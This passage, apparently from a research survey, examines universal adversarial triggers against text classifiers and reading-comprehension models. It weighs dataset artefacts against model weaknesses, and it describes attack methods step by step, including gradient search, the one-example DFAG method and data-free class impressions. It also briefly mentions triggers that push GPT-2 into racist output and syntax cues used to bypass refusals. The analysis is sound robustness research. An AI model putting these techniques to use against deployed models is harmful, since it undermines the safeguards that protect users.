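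On SNLI, this test picked out many words that PMI misses. The two highest-scoring words for the neutral class are "for" and "to", probably because workers added purposes like "to catch a stick". A high z-score shows that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation may still be weak. Knowing that a text contains word D, for example, raises the probability of the class only from 50% to 60%. PMI measures the strength of the correlation, which probably matters more to an attacker who can add only a few words.

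### Artefacts, predictive words, shortcuts and non-robust features

Researchers often use these terms loosely, and the differences matter when the question is why a trigger works.

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | A correlation created by the way people built the dataset | "Nobody" in SNLI's contradictions |
| Legitimately predictive word | A correlation that follows from the word's meaning | "Horrible" in a bad review |
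| Shortcut | A decision rule in a model that relies on an easy cue | Answering "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears |
| Non-robust feature | A useful signal that an attacker can reverse with a permitted change | A faint pixel pattern typical of cat photos |

A shortcut can rely on an artefact or on a legitimately predictive word. A model that labels every review containing "horrible" as negative will usually be right, but it will misclassify "horrible title, wonderful film".

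The last term comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who studied image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With the label y coded as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

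where E is the average over the data. It is also robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To show that classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training photos in CIFAR-10. They changed each photo very slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A photo that still looked like a dog could now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photos alone and tested it on normal photos with their true labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when they had given every photo in a class the same wrong label. Guessing among the ten classes would get 10% right. In the second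 version, the features a person would recognise as a dog's were always paired with the same wrong label, so the classifier must have learned from the slight changes.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are not chance patterns in a finite training sample. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that this explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on different samples can all learn the same useful signals. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite a researcher who built some that don't.

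However, the experiment does not rule out artefacts in Gururangan and colleagues' sense. The test photos come from the same collection as the training photos, so both would have any quirks in how people assembled the collection. SNLI's artefacts carry over to its test set for the same reason, which is why a hypothesis-only classifier can score 67% there.

Whether a feature is non-robust also depends on what the attacker may do. An attacker who may add any word can fake the presence of "horrible" as easily as that of "nobody", so both are non-robust by this definition. With text, "robust feature" can also mean a feature that still predicts the correct label when accidental patterns in the training data are absent. This second sense is more useful for separating artefacts from meaning, because only "horrible" is robust in this sense.

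### Should a single word ever determine the label?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, which would include any correlation involving "horrible". A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so the meaning depends on how the words combine. They call a task a "competency problem" if no single word, taken alone, makes any label more likely than another. A dataset for such a task should have the same property.

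They also explain why real datasets don't. Suppose "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews if people had no habits of wording. Now suppose that someone who has written a negative review containing "amazing" throws it away with probability r and starts again. All the positive reviews with the word survive, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones do, so the proportion that are positive becomes

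1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The proportion is 50% when r = 0 and 67% when r = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as r approaches 1. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the proportion unchanged and only makes the correlation easier to detect.

Sentiment is a hard case for this argument, because words like "amazing" do express an opinion. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They object only if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

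Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that not all such correlations are spurious. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. In his model of simple review sentences, the adjective and the verb phrase are both uninformative about sentiment only if writers negate exactly half the time, in both positive and negative reviews. Real reviewers presumably write "delicious" far more often than "not delicious". He concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious, and that identifying spurious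 features requires knowledge of the task.

Eisenstein's distinction is better for explaining triggers. If every word that correlates with a label is an artefact, then so is "horrible", and almost any successful sentiment trigger would count as evidence for the artefact explanation. On his account, the trigger word "comedy" resembles "pizza", because its association with praise could easily differ in another collection.

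"Nobody" in SNLI falls between the two. It isn't irrelevant in the way "pizza" is, because adding or removing a negation often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such mixed cases are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant features. "Nobody" is an artefact because of where its correlation with the contradiction label comes from. According to Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

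### Whether a model uses the word

PMI is computed from the dataset alone, so a high score cannot show that a given model relies on the word. The model may have learned a more reliable feature, or may never have learned to use the word as a cue.

Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues caution that a lone word is a very unnatural input, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

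In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) identified ten cues in MultiNLI that correlate with a label, then had GPT-4o rewrite examples in full sentences to remove the cue without changing the correct label. They counted a cue as used if the model's probability for the associated label fell after the rewrite. BERT used nine of the ten. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, used six of those nine, and the three it did not use were contradiction cues. Neither model used the tenth cue, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten. In a check of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. A rewrite often removed several cues at once, so the effect of any one cue may be smaller than it appears.

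The same method found no reliance on sentiment words. BERT used none of the correlated words that occurred often enough to test, five on SST-2 and eight on a larger set of film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label records. But a rewrite that keeps a review's sentiment will probably replace one opinion word with another, so the result shows that BERT does not depend on one particular word, not whether adding "horrible" would change its answer.

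### Do current models still exploit such cues?

A general language model may never have trained on the dataset researchers test it on, so it may have had no chance to learn that dataset's artefacts. It can still use cues that many datasets share, or shortcuts it learned in its general training.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, tested two versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the hypotheses alone. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21% and 29%, compared with 77% to 88% when they also saw the premises. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and the paper infers that the dataset is free of simple artefacts. This seems too strong, because a model can score low even when the hypotheses contain clues. Without a premise, "neutral" is a sensible answer to almost everything, and a model that always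 gave it would score about 17% on F1 averaged over three equally common labels. A classifier trained on SEA-NLI's own hypotheses would be a better test.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which language models were surprisingly accurate when they saw the answer options but not the question. On ARC and MMLU, which contain school and college questions, accuracy was much higher with the question, so the models were not relying on the options alone. On the graduate-level SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with or without the question when they did not reason first. Their normal scores may come from cues in the options, or the questions may have been too hard for them, so that seeing the question did not help much.

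Some cues concern grammar instead of vocabulary. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models learn to associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas, and an attacker can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the data containing the correlation. They did not test reasoning models.

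Similar correlations exist in data about which of several answers people prefer. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a benchmark for the models that score answers during training, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals correlated with the preference labels. They did not test whether any model relies on these cues.

Negation still causes errors in recent models, but of a different kind. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models gave the same answer as they had without the "not", such as "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. SNLI's association between negation and contradiction cannot explain this error, because the SNLI models gave "nobody" too much weight, while these models often give "not" too little.

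## Whether triggers are made of artefacts

Wallace and colleagues explained the success of their SNLI triggers by dataset artefacts. Their reasoning amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Some words correlate with a label because of how people made the dataset.
2. A model trained on that dataset uses those words to choose a label.
3. Gradient search finds the words to which the model gives the most weight.

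C: Therefore, triggers are made of artefacts.

The first premise needs word counts and some knowledge of how the dataset was created. The second needs experiments on the model. The third needs a comparison of the words the search returns with other words.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A model could use "nobody" but give more weight to a word that correlates with no label, and the search would then return that word. The argument also has to assume that the most heavily weighted words are the artefacts, and most of the experiments below bear on this assumption.

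For SNLI, the habits of crowd workers make the first premise fairly secure, and the single-word tests by Gardner and colleagues support the second. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for further support in BERT. They estimated how much each word contributed to a prediction, then checked whether the top contributors had high local mutual information (LMI) with the label. LMI is PMI multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together:

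LMI(word, class) = p(word, class) × log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ].

The word that contributed most to the model's prediction was among the top 5% by LMI in 25.3% of examples on MultiNLI and 10.8% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Du and colleagues conclude that models overuse such words. But LMI favours frequent words, and the top 5% includes stop words and punctuation. A word picked at random from a sentence would often be in the top 5% too, so the figures mean little without a baseline.

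### Trigger words and PMI on SNLI

Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by their PMI with each label and looked up the percentiles of ten triggers for each target class. A word at the 99th percentile has a higher PMI than 99% of the vocabulary.

| Target class | Triggers above the 95th percentile | Lowest-ranked triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | none (97.1), zombies (98.5) |
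| Neutral | 8 of 10 | adoptive (27.2), underpaid (75.2) |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | conspicuous (22.1), environments (30.8) |

"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. Only one word in 20 is above the 95th percentile, so chance can't explain the overlap between triggers and artefacts.

The exceptions may be weaker counterevidence than they look. Smoothing pulls the PMI of rare words towards zero, so a low percentile for "adoptive" is a poor guide to its true correlation. The model may also have treated "adoptive" like "siblings" and "brothers", two other neutral triggers with very high PMI, because GloVe gives related words similar embeddings. In that case, the artefact would be the topic of family relationships rather than any one word.

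Overlap is still weak evidence that artefacts make the triggers work. High-PMI words could share some other property that makes them effective, and a list of successful triggers leaves out any high-PMI words that would have failed. So Wallace and colleagues also chose words for their high PMI with contradiction and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model (DA), normally 89.46%, fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

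This is much better evidence, because the words were chosen using only the dataset, not the model. The artefact explanation predicted that they would still lower the model's accuracy, and that prediction could have failed. If triggers worked because of some oddity in the model's embeddings, there would be no reason to expect "tv" to have any effect. The result for "tv" is the most convincing of the three, since "tv" is not a negation and yet lowered accuracy more than "no" did.

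But three words are a small sample, and Wallace and colleagues report only the model's accuracy, not which wrong label it predicted. They also report no control with random words, which matters because the model might stop predicting entailment when *any* unrelated word precedes the hypothesis.

### A control, and a newer model

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, supply the missing control. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, which has the same architecture as BERT, on SNLI and tested it with triggers computed on ESIM and with words drawn at random from SNLI's vocabulary. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

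| Correct label | No added word | Random words | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23 | 71.20 | 25.78 |
| Neutral | 86.70 | 83.98 | 25.76 |
| Contradiction | 91.06 | 91.57 | 83.63 |

Adding random words lowered accuracy on entailed pairs by 19 points, mostly because the model switched its prediction to neutral. That is arguably reasonable, since a stray word like "diners" can add something that isn't in the premise. The triggers lowered accuracy by 64 points, so about 45 points of the drop depend on which word the attacker adds. Random words barely lowered accuracy on neutral pairs.

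The two sets of words also differ as the artefact explanation requires. The label is contradiction for 96% of the hypotheses that contain "cats" and neutral for all those that contain "joyously". For the random words that Verma and Agarwal list, the most common label accounts for only 38% to 62% of hypotheses. *MINIMAL* (2021) reports that triggers computed from hypotheses alone work as well as those computed from both sentences, as expected if the weakness lies in the hypotheses.

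The triggers did less damage to ELECTRA than to the 2019 models, but this doesn't show that ELECTRA is more robust, because Verma and Agarwal didn't run the search on ELECTRA itself. A search on ELECTRA might turn up more damaging trigger words.

A more serious problem is that "nobody" may not cause a real error, and the same doubt arises in fact-checking. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on FEVER to judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. Triggers chosen to turn "supports" into "refutes" cut the F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.060. But many of the strongest triggers were words like "nothing" and "nowhere", and putting "none" in front of a true claim may make "refutes" the correct label. When Atanasova and colleagues made the search favour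 words that preserved the claim's meaning, F1 fell only to 0.702.

If SNLI is similar, the results for "nobody" and "no" exaggerate how badly the models fail. "Cats" and "tv" are better examples of failure. Another option is to add a negation that doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) did this by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every MultiNLI hypothesis.

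### Why triggers rarely produce entailment

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models infer entailment from words shared by the premise and hypothesis, which a fixed trigger can't supply. A trigger usually reduces this overlap, since it adds a word that the premise lacks.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) provides independent evidence that models have this bias. It tests them on pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". DA, ESIM and BERT, all trained on MultiNLI, classified most such pairs as entailment. MultiNLI's training set rewards this, since 2,158 examples fit the overlap rule and only 261 break it. Overlap therefore seems to be an artefact that models use but that no universal trigger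 can supply, because gradient search can find only artefacts that consist of words an attacker can add.

Verma and Agarwal propose another explanation for why contradictions are hard to attack. Contradictions often contain words that give away their label, and a trigger has to outweigh those words. By their count, the five words most correlated with contradiction occur 312 times, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. These counts are low for a dataset of SNLI's size, so the explanation would work only if there were many more giveaway words. Verma and Agarwal don't report whether contradictions without such words are easier to flip, which would test the explanation directly.

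Word overlap explains why neutral pairs don't become entailment, but not why contradictions so rarely become neutral even though the neutral class has strong artefacts of its own. Giveaway words explain why contradictions are hard to change, but not why neutral pairs are.

The direction of the errors could also arise without artefacts, because adding information to a statement makes it harder for the statement to be true. An added detail can make an entailed hypothesis neutral or contradictory, and a neutral one contradictory, but a contradiction stays a contradiction. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts a premise about a man playing guitar, and so does "joyously the man is asleep". If the model read the trigger as an extra detail, sound reasoning would therefore shift its predictions in roughly the direction observed. FEVER shows a similar pattern. Triggers designed to produce "supports"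 lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.749 on refuted claims, and from 0.817 to 0.793 on unsettled ones.

This doesn't justify the size of the effect, because putting "championship" in front of a sentence adds no meaningful detail. But it makes the asymmetry weak evidence for any particular artefact. The main evidence for overlap bias is McCoy and colleagues' test.

### The counter-case: SQuAD

The artefact explanation accounts for triggers much less well on SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues attacked BiDAF, a reading comprehension model with GloVe embeddings. For each type of question, they fixed a target answer and searched for words to put around it. For "where" questions, the target was "new york", and one search returned "; into where : new york where people where where". With this string in front of the paragraph, BiDAF answered "new york" to 42.9% of "where" questions.

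The PMI analysis was adapted to SQuAD by computing PMI between the question type and the four tokens before and after each correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI of the words before answers to "why" questions. In the trigger for "when" questions, the target was "january 2014", and six of the eight tokens around it were at or above the 94th percentile for PMI. The other two, "bani" and "evergreen", never appeared near an answer to a "when" question.

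The "when" trigger looks largely like an artefact when judged by overlap alone, but the reverse test gives a different result. Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers for each question type by choosing randomly from the ten words with the highest PMI, and kept the one with the best average over five models. The table gives the percentage success rates on BiDAF.

| Question type | Target answer alone | Best trigger from high-PMI words | Trigger from gradient search |
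|---|---|---|---|
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |

Wallace and colleagues' description of the high-PMI triggers as slightly better than the bare answer is right for "when" and "where" questions, but not for "who" or "why" questions. The success rate nearly doubled for "who" questions, and the high-PMI words achieved nothing for "why" questions.

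This is partly because word order matters on SQuAD, and PMI doesn't measure it. Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around each target answer ten times.

| Question type | Original order | Average of ten shuffles | Best shuffle | Original order, at the end of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 39.4 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 13.9 |
| Where | 42.9 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 31.6 |
| Who | 34.4 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 13.5 |
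| Why | 31.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 37.4 |

For "when" questions, shuffled versions of the trigger were on average less effective than "january 2014" alone. The best shuffle usually worked nearly as well as the original, so several orders can work, but the "why" trigger almost stopped working in any other order. It was also the only trigger that worked better when moved to the end of the paragraph.

Wallace and colleagues tried only 20 of the 100 million combinations that ten candidates in each of eight positions allow, which weakens the reverse test as evidence against artefacts. An untested arrangement of high-PMI words might do well. They rightly limit their conclusion to the claim that basic associations between tokens can't fully explain the SQuAD triggers.

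### Matching the answer to the question word

Wallace and colleagues found a better explanation in how the model uses the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) had tested systems on only the first few words of each question. Wallace and colleagues cut every question to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and then added the triggers. The attack succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions.

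When the question is only "where?", the model picks "new york" over every other place in the paragraph. This isn't exactly a mistake, because "where?" alone has no single correct answer. The comparison with full "where" questions is more informative. The attack succeeded on 42.9% of those, so the remaining words prevented it more than half the time. The model does use these words, but often not enough to reject an answer of the right type in the right surrounding text.

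Two further experiments fit this account. In the first, Wallace and colleagues replaced the target answers and left the surrounding words alone. "Los angeles" succeeded on 49.2% of "where" questions and "april 2015" on 45.3% of "when" questions, both higher rates than with the original answers. The surrounding words seem to mark whatever they enclose as a place or a date. In the second, they removed words from the triggers. This always weakened the attack on BiDAF but could strengthen the attack on a version with ELMo embeddings. Shortening the "where" trigger to "where new york where where where" raised its success on the ELMo version from 30.7% to 51.3%.

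The second result also counts against a purely data-based explanation. Both models were trained on SQuAD, so if a word helps the attack on one and hinders it on the other, its effect must depend on something in the models. The target answer and the repeated question word worked on both.

Type matching may itself come from the dataset. If a typical SQuAD paragraph contained only one plausible date, a model could learn to answer "when" questions by finding the date, and training would rarely correct this habit. PMI for single words would not detect this shortcut, just as it does not detect word overlap in SNLI.

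The triggers have some effect on newer models too. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on Wallace and colleagues' triggers, which were not optimised for BERT. Its F1 score fell by 8.3 points on "where" questions, 8.6 on "who", 9.4 on "when" and 16.8 on "why". F1 measures how closely BERT's answers match the correct ones, so these figures don't show how often it gave the target answer.

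### How much the data alone can explain

The reverse test can also show how much of a trigger's strength comes from word statistics. Arockiaraj and colleagues tried a version on SST film reviews, building triggers from the most frequent words in each class after removing common ones. "Bad much characters" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 38.1%, while the gradient trigger cut it to 8.6%. But "bad bad bad" cut it to 37.8%, so "much" and "characters" may have contributed nothing. The experiment mainly confirms that a sentiment classifier reacts to "bad", which is a real sign of a negative review rather than an artefact.

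Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) provide a cleaner comparison in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, to find unfair clauses in online terms of service, then tried to make it label unfair clauses as fair by adding eight words each time.

| Source of the eight words | Examples | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| No added words | | 80% |
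| Highest PMI with "fair" | berlin, android, organiser | about 76% |
| Highest LMI with "fair" | information, payment, must | about 60% |
| Gradient search | testimony, opposing, testify | as low as 12.8% |

PMI did badly, perhaps because it favours rare words, which a model can learn little from. LMI did better because it also gives weight to frequency. A failed reverse test may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong statistic. Even so, the LMI words account for about 20 points of a fall of up to 67.

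Xu and colleagues report no test with random words, and about 90% of the clauses in their data are fair, so the model might label a clause "fair" whenever it looks odd. That can't be the whole explanation, because a trigger meant to change the label from "fair" to "unfair" cut accuracy on fair clauses to 9.0%.

The search found words such as "testimony" and "testify", courtroom words that terms of service probably seldom use. LEGAL-BERT may have learned its associations with them in pretraining rather than from the labelled clauses. If so, counting words in the fine-tuning data would not explain why they work. Xu and colleagues didn't check how these words correlate with the labels, so this remains a guess.

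The argument's conclusion is therefore too general. On SNLI, artefacts are sufficient, since an attacker with only the dataset can pick a word like "tv" and reduce a model's accuracy on entailed pairs to almost zero. On SQuAD and in the contract data, the same approach achieves only part of the effect of gradient search, and the rest must come from patterns that single-word counts miss or from the models themselves.

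## Building a trigger from one example, or from none

The gradient search that Wallace and colleagues ran needed about 900 labelled examples for SST and 9,000 for SNLI. But if the weakness is in the model, an attacker may not need any examples. Li and colleagues tried the search with a single example, and Singla, Parekh and colleagues tried it with none in *MINIMAL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022.

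Earlier work by Wallace and colleagues hinted that this might work. They also searched for a string that would make GPT-2, a language model that continues a given text, produce racist output. They first optimised the string over many user inputs, then left the inputs out and got similar results, although they still needed thirty handwritten examples of the output they wanted.

### What the examples contribute

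Using a batch of examples in the search makes the gradient less noisy and filters out words that work on only one text.

In the earlier worked example, the attacker averaged the gradients of two positive reviews and chose candidate C. Suppose the attacker has only the first review, with the gradient (1.0, −0.5). Candidate A then scores 1.0, B −0.5, C −1.5 and D −0.5, so the attacker still chooses C. The second review alone would also lead to C, with a score of −1.3.

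One review is enough here only because C is available. If C were on the list of banned sentiment words, B and D would tie at −0.5. The second review would break the tie, since B lowers the loss on it by an estimated 1.1 and D raises it by 0.9, but an attacker with only the first review might pick D. A single example is therefore enough only if some words, like C, have a large effect on the model in the same direction on nearly every text.

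### DFAG step by step

Li and colleagues call their method Data-Free Adjusted Gradient, or DFAG. It works as follows.

1. Take one text x that does not belong to the target class. If the target is "negative", any positive review will do.
2. Put the current trigger t in front of x.
3. Replace each token of t ⊕ x with its embedding. Call the resulting list of vectors e.
4. Make K altered copies of e, known as pseudo-samples.
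5. On each copy, compute the gradient of the loss for the target class at the trigger's positions, and average the K gradients.
6. Choose new trigger words with the usual token-replacement formula, using the average gradient.
7. Go back to step 2. Stop after ten rounds, or sooner if the loss has not fallen for more than three rounds.

Li and colleagues set K to 10, so a full search takes at most 100 gradients.

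DFAG uses the copies because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. A network's output can change sharply over a tiny distance, so the gradient at one text's position may reflect a local irregularity instead of the general slope. In a batch of real texts, the gradients from the other examples outweigh an odd one. DFAG has only one example, so it samples points around it.

The first variant adds random noise:

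e_i = e + η_i, where η_i ~ N(0, σ²), for i = 1, …, K.

Every number in e changes by a small random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.01. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which explains a model's prediction by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input.

Suppose the first review in the worked example sits on a small bump in the loss, where the gradient is (−2.0, 1.0) instead of (1.0, −0.5). This gradient alone would make A look best, at −2.0, and C worst, at 3.0. But if only one of ten noisy copies lands on the bump and the other nine have the gradient (1.0, −0.5), the average is (0.7, −0.35), and C is again the best candidate, at −1.05.

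The second variant shrinks the example:

e_i = (i / K) × e, for i = 1, …, K.

With K = 10, a word with the embedding (2, −1) becomes (0.2, −0.1) in the first copy and (0.4, −0.2) in the second, and reaches full size in the tenth. The copies are evenly spaced along a straight line from the origin, where every number is zero, to the example. This idea comes from Integrated Gradients, another method of explaining predictions, which adds up the gradients along such a path.

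Pseudo-samples serve only the first of the two purposes. Noise of 0.01 leaves the copies almost identical to the original, and the shrunken copies still represent the same words in the same order. Ten noisy copies of the first review could not usefully break the tie between B and D, because they contain no information about the second review. If DFAG still finds a good trigger, the model probably responds similarly to the chosen words across many texts.

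Li and colleagues do not compare DFAG with the plain gradient of one example, so it is unclear how much the pseudo-samples help.

### How well one example works

Li and colleagues attacked 36 classifiers with different architectures and embeddings, twelve each for SST-2, Yelp and AG News. The target class was "negative" for the two review datasets and "Business" for AG News. Their baseline was Wallace and colleagues' search over batches of real examples. The table gives the average success rate over the twelve classifiers for each dataset. The last column averages the results of whichever DFAG variant did better on each classifier.

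| Dataset | Baseline | DFAG with noise | DFAG with shrinking | Better variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67% | 49% | 60% | 65% |
| Yelp | 62% | 33% | 29% | 51% |
| AG News | 32% | 34% | 25% | 34% |

On SST-2, the better variant equalled or slightly beat the baseline on all nine classifiers that did not use BERT embeddings, so one review was about as useful as a whole set. The close match on AG News is less informative, because the attacks had no effect on three of the twelve classifiers and almost none on several others.

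The averages hide some extreme differences between individual classifiers. The ones below learned their embeddings during training unless the table names another source.

| Classifier | Baseline | DFAG with noise | DFAG with shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LSTM | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| SST-2, CNN | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SST-2, LSTM with BERT | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 55% | 26% | 100% |
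| Yelp, CNN | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Yelp, CNN with FastText | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| AG News, CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DFAG fails most clearly against the Yelp CNN. The baseline found a trigger that worked on every test review outside the target class, while neither DFAG variant found one that worked on any. Li and colleagues describe both variants as weak against CNNs on Yelp, but the shrinking variant achieved 98% with FastText embeddings.

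They don't explain the failure. One possible cause is that a CNN keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a trigger word gets zero gradient unless it falls within a window that produces one of those responses. In a long Yelp review, an uninformative starting trigger may not produce the strongest response for any filter, so the search would have no gradient to follow. A little noise would seldom change this. Across a batch of reviews, however, the trigger would probably produce a strongest response at least occasionally. But this explanation doesn't account for the shrinking variant's success on the FastText version.

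The result was the opposite on the Yelp LSTM, where DFAG reached 100% and the baseline only 55%, so the baseline is not an upper limit. It may have produced a mediocre trigger in that case. Li and colleagues used one example per attack and do not report how the results change with a different example, so some of the gaps in either direction may be due to chance.

Their summary of the results also favours DFAG. They divide its success rate by the baseline's, using whichever DFAG variant did better on each classifier, and report that DFAG was more than half as effective as the baseline in most cases. Over all 36 classifiers, the better variant averaged 50%, compared with 54% for the baseline, but an attacker who always used the same variant would have averaged only 38% or 39%.

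Choosing between the variants may not be hard in practice. Where they differ, one is often near 0% and the other near 100%, so an attacker could find out which trigger works by testing them on a few handwritten reviews. But the attacker would then be using several examples instead of one.

### Whether both searches find the same words

If the weakness is in the model, different searches on the same model should often lead to the same words. Li and colleagues counted how many trigger tokens DFAG and the baseline shared.

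| Dataset | Vocabulary size | Tokens compared | Shared tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17,356 | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| AG News | 114,068 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Yelp | 746,663 | 8 | 1 | 12% |

They conclude from the overlap that the vulnerability may be inherent in the models. The SST-2 figure supports this, since two random selections of 21 words from such a vocabulary would almost never share a word. But the two searches were not fully independent, because they used the same replacement formula on the same classifiers, and DFAG's one example was the first example in the baseline's data.

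Li and colleagues suspect that the overlap is lower on Yelp and AG News because those datasets have larger vocabularies. A larger vocabulary probably contains more near-equivalents, such as misspellings and variants of a word, so two searches could exploit the same weakness with different tokens. The counts are also so small that one more match on Yelp would have doubled the overlap to 25%.

Low overlap is therefore poor evidence against a shared weakness. On the Yelp self-attention classifier with GloVe embeddings, DFAG with noise needed only one example to match the baseline's success rate of 97%, whether or not the two methods chose the same words.

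### Class impressions

DFAG still needs one text, but an attacker without any can use the model to generate synthetic ones. This approach comes from research on images in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018), which treats a network's weights as a memory of its training.

They start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels until the classifier assigns it to a chosen category with high confidence. The result, which they call a class impression, need not look like a real photo. For each impression, they choose a confidence level at random between 55% and 99% and stop when the classifier reaches it, so that the impressions vary in how hard they are to classify, as real photos do.

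Mopuri and colleagues made ten impressions for each of 1,000 categories and used them to train a second network that produces universal perturbations. On average over six classifiers, the perturbations changed 76.4% of predictions on real photos. The earlier method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses real photos, changed 84.7%, and the best previous method that used no data changed 56.6%. Random noise of the same strength changed 10.3%.

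Impressions fell short of real photos by less than 2 percentage points on a classifier called VGG-F, but by 23 points on the much deeper ResNet-152.

Singla and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Their attack consists of two searches, both of which use the token-replacement formula from HotFlip. For a class c and a target class ỹ, the attacker

- chooses a text x to minimise L(c, f(x)), which gives an impression of class c, and
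- chooses a trigger t to minimise the average of L(ỹ, f(t ⊕ x)) over many impressions x of class c.

To turn positive reviews negative, for example, the attacker starts with "the the the" and replaces the words until the classifier is confident that the text is positive. Repeating this with different starting words and lengths produces a varied set of impressions. The search sometimes picks at random from the best few replacements instead of the best one, so that not every impression is an extreme case. The second search then runs on these impressions as it would on real reviews. Singla and colleagues used 300 impressions for SST, 400 for SNLI and 300 for the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

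The sentiment impressions read like lists of praise and insults. One for the positive class contains "energizes", "enthrall", "captivating" and "artistry", and one for the negative class contains "spiritless", "ill-conceived" and "uncharismatically". A reader could guess the task from these lists alone, so someone with access to the model can learn a good deal about its training data.

The impressions for SNLI are much harder to interpret. In one pair that Singla and colleagues generated for entailment, the premise includes "gecko", "teetotalers" and "sprinter", and the hypothesis includes "civilization", "biathlon" and "muffler". The two sentences have no words in common, although models tend to infer entailment from shared words. The example suggests that a model can also predict entailment without shared words, though "sprinter" and "biathlon" may have similar embeddings and so provide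 a looser kind of overlap.

### Results without any examples

On SST, triggers from impressions were almost exactly as effective as those from real reviews. The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM classifier in per cent.

| Attack | Examples used | Trigger | Before | After |
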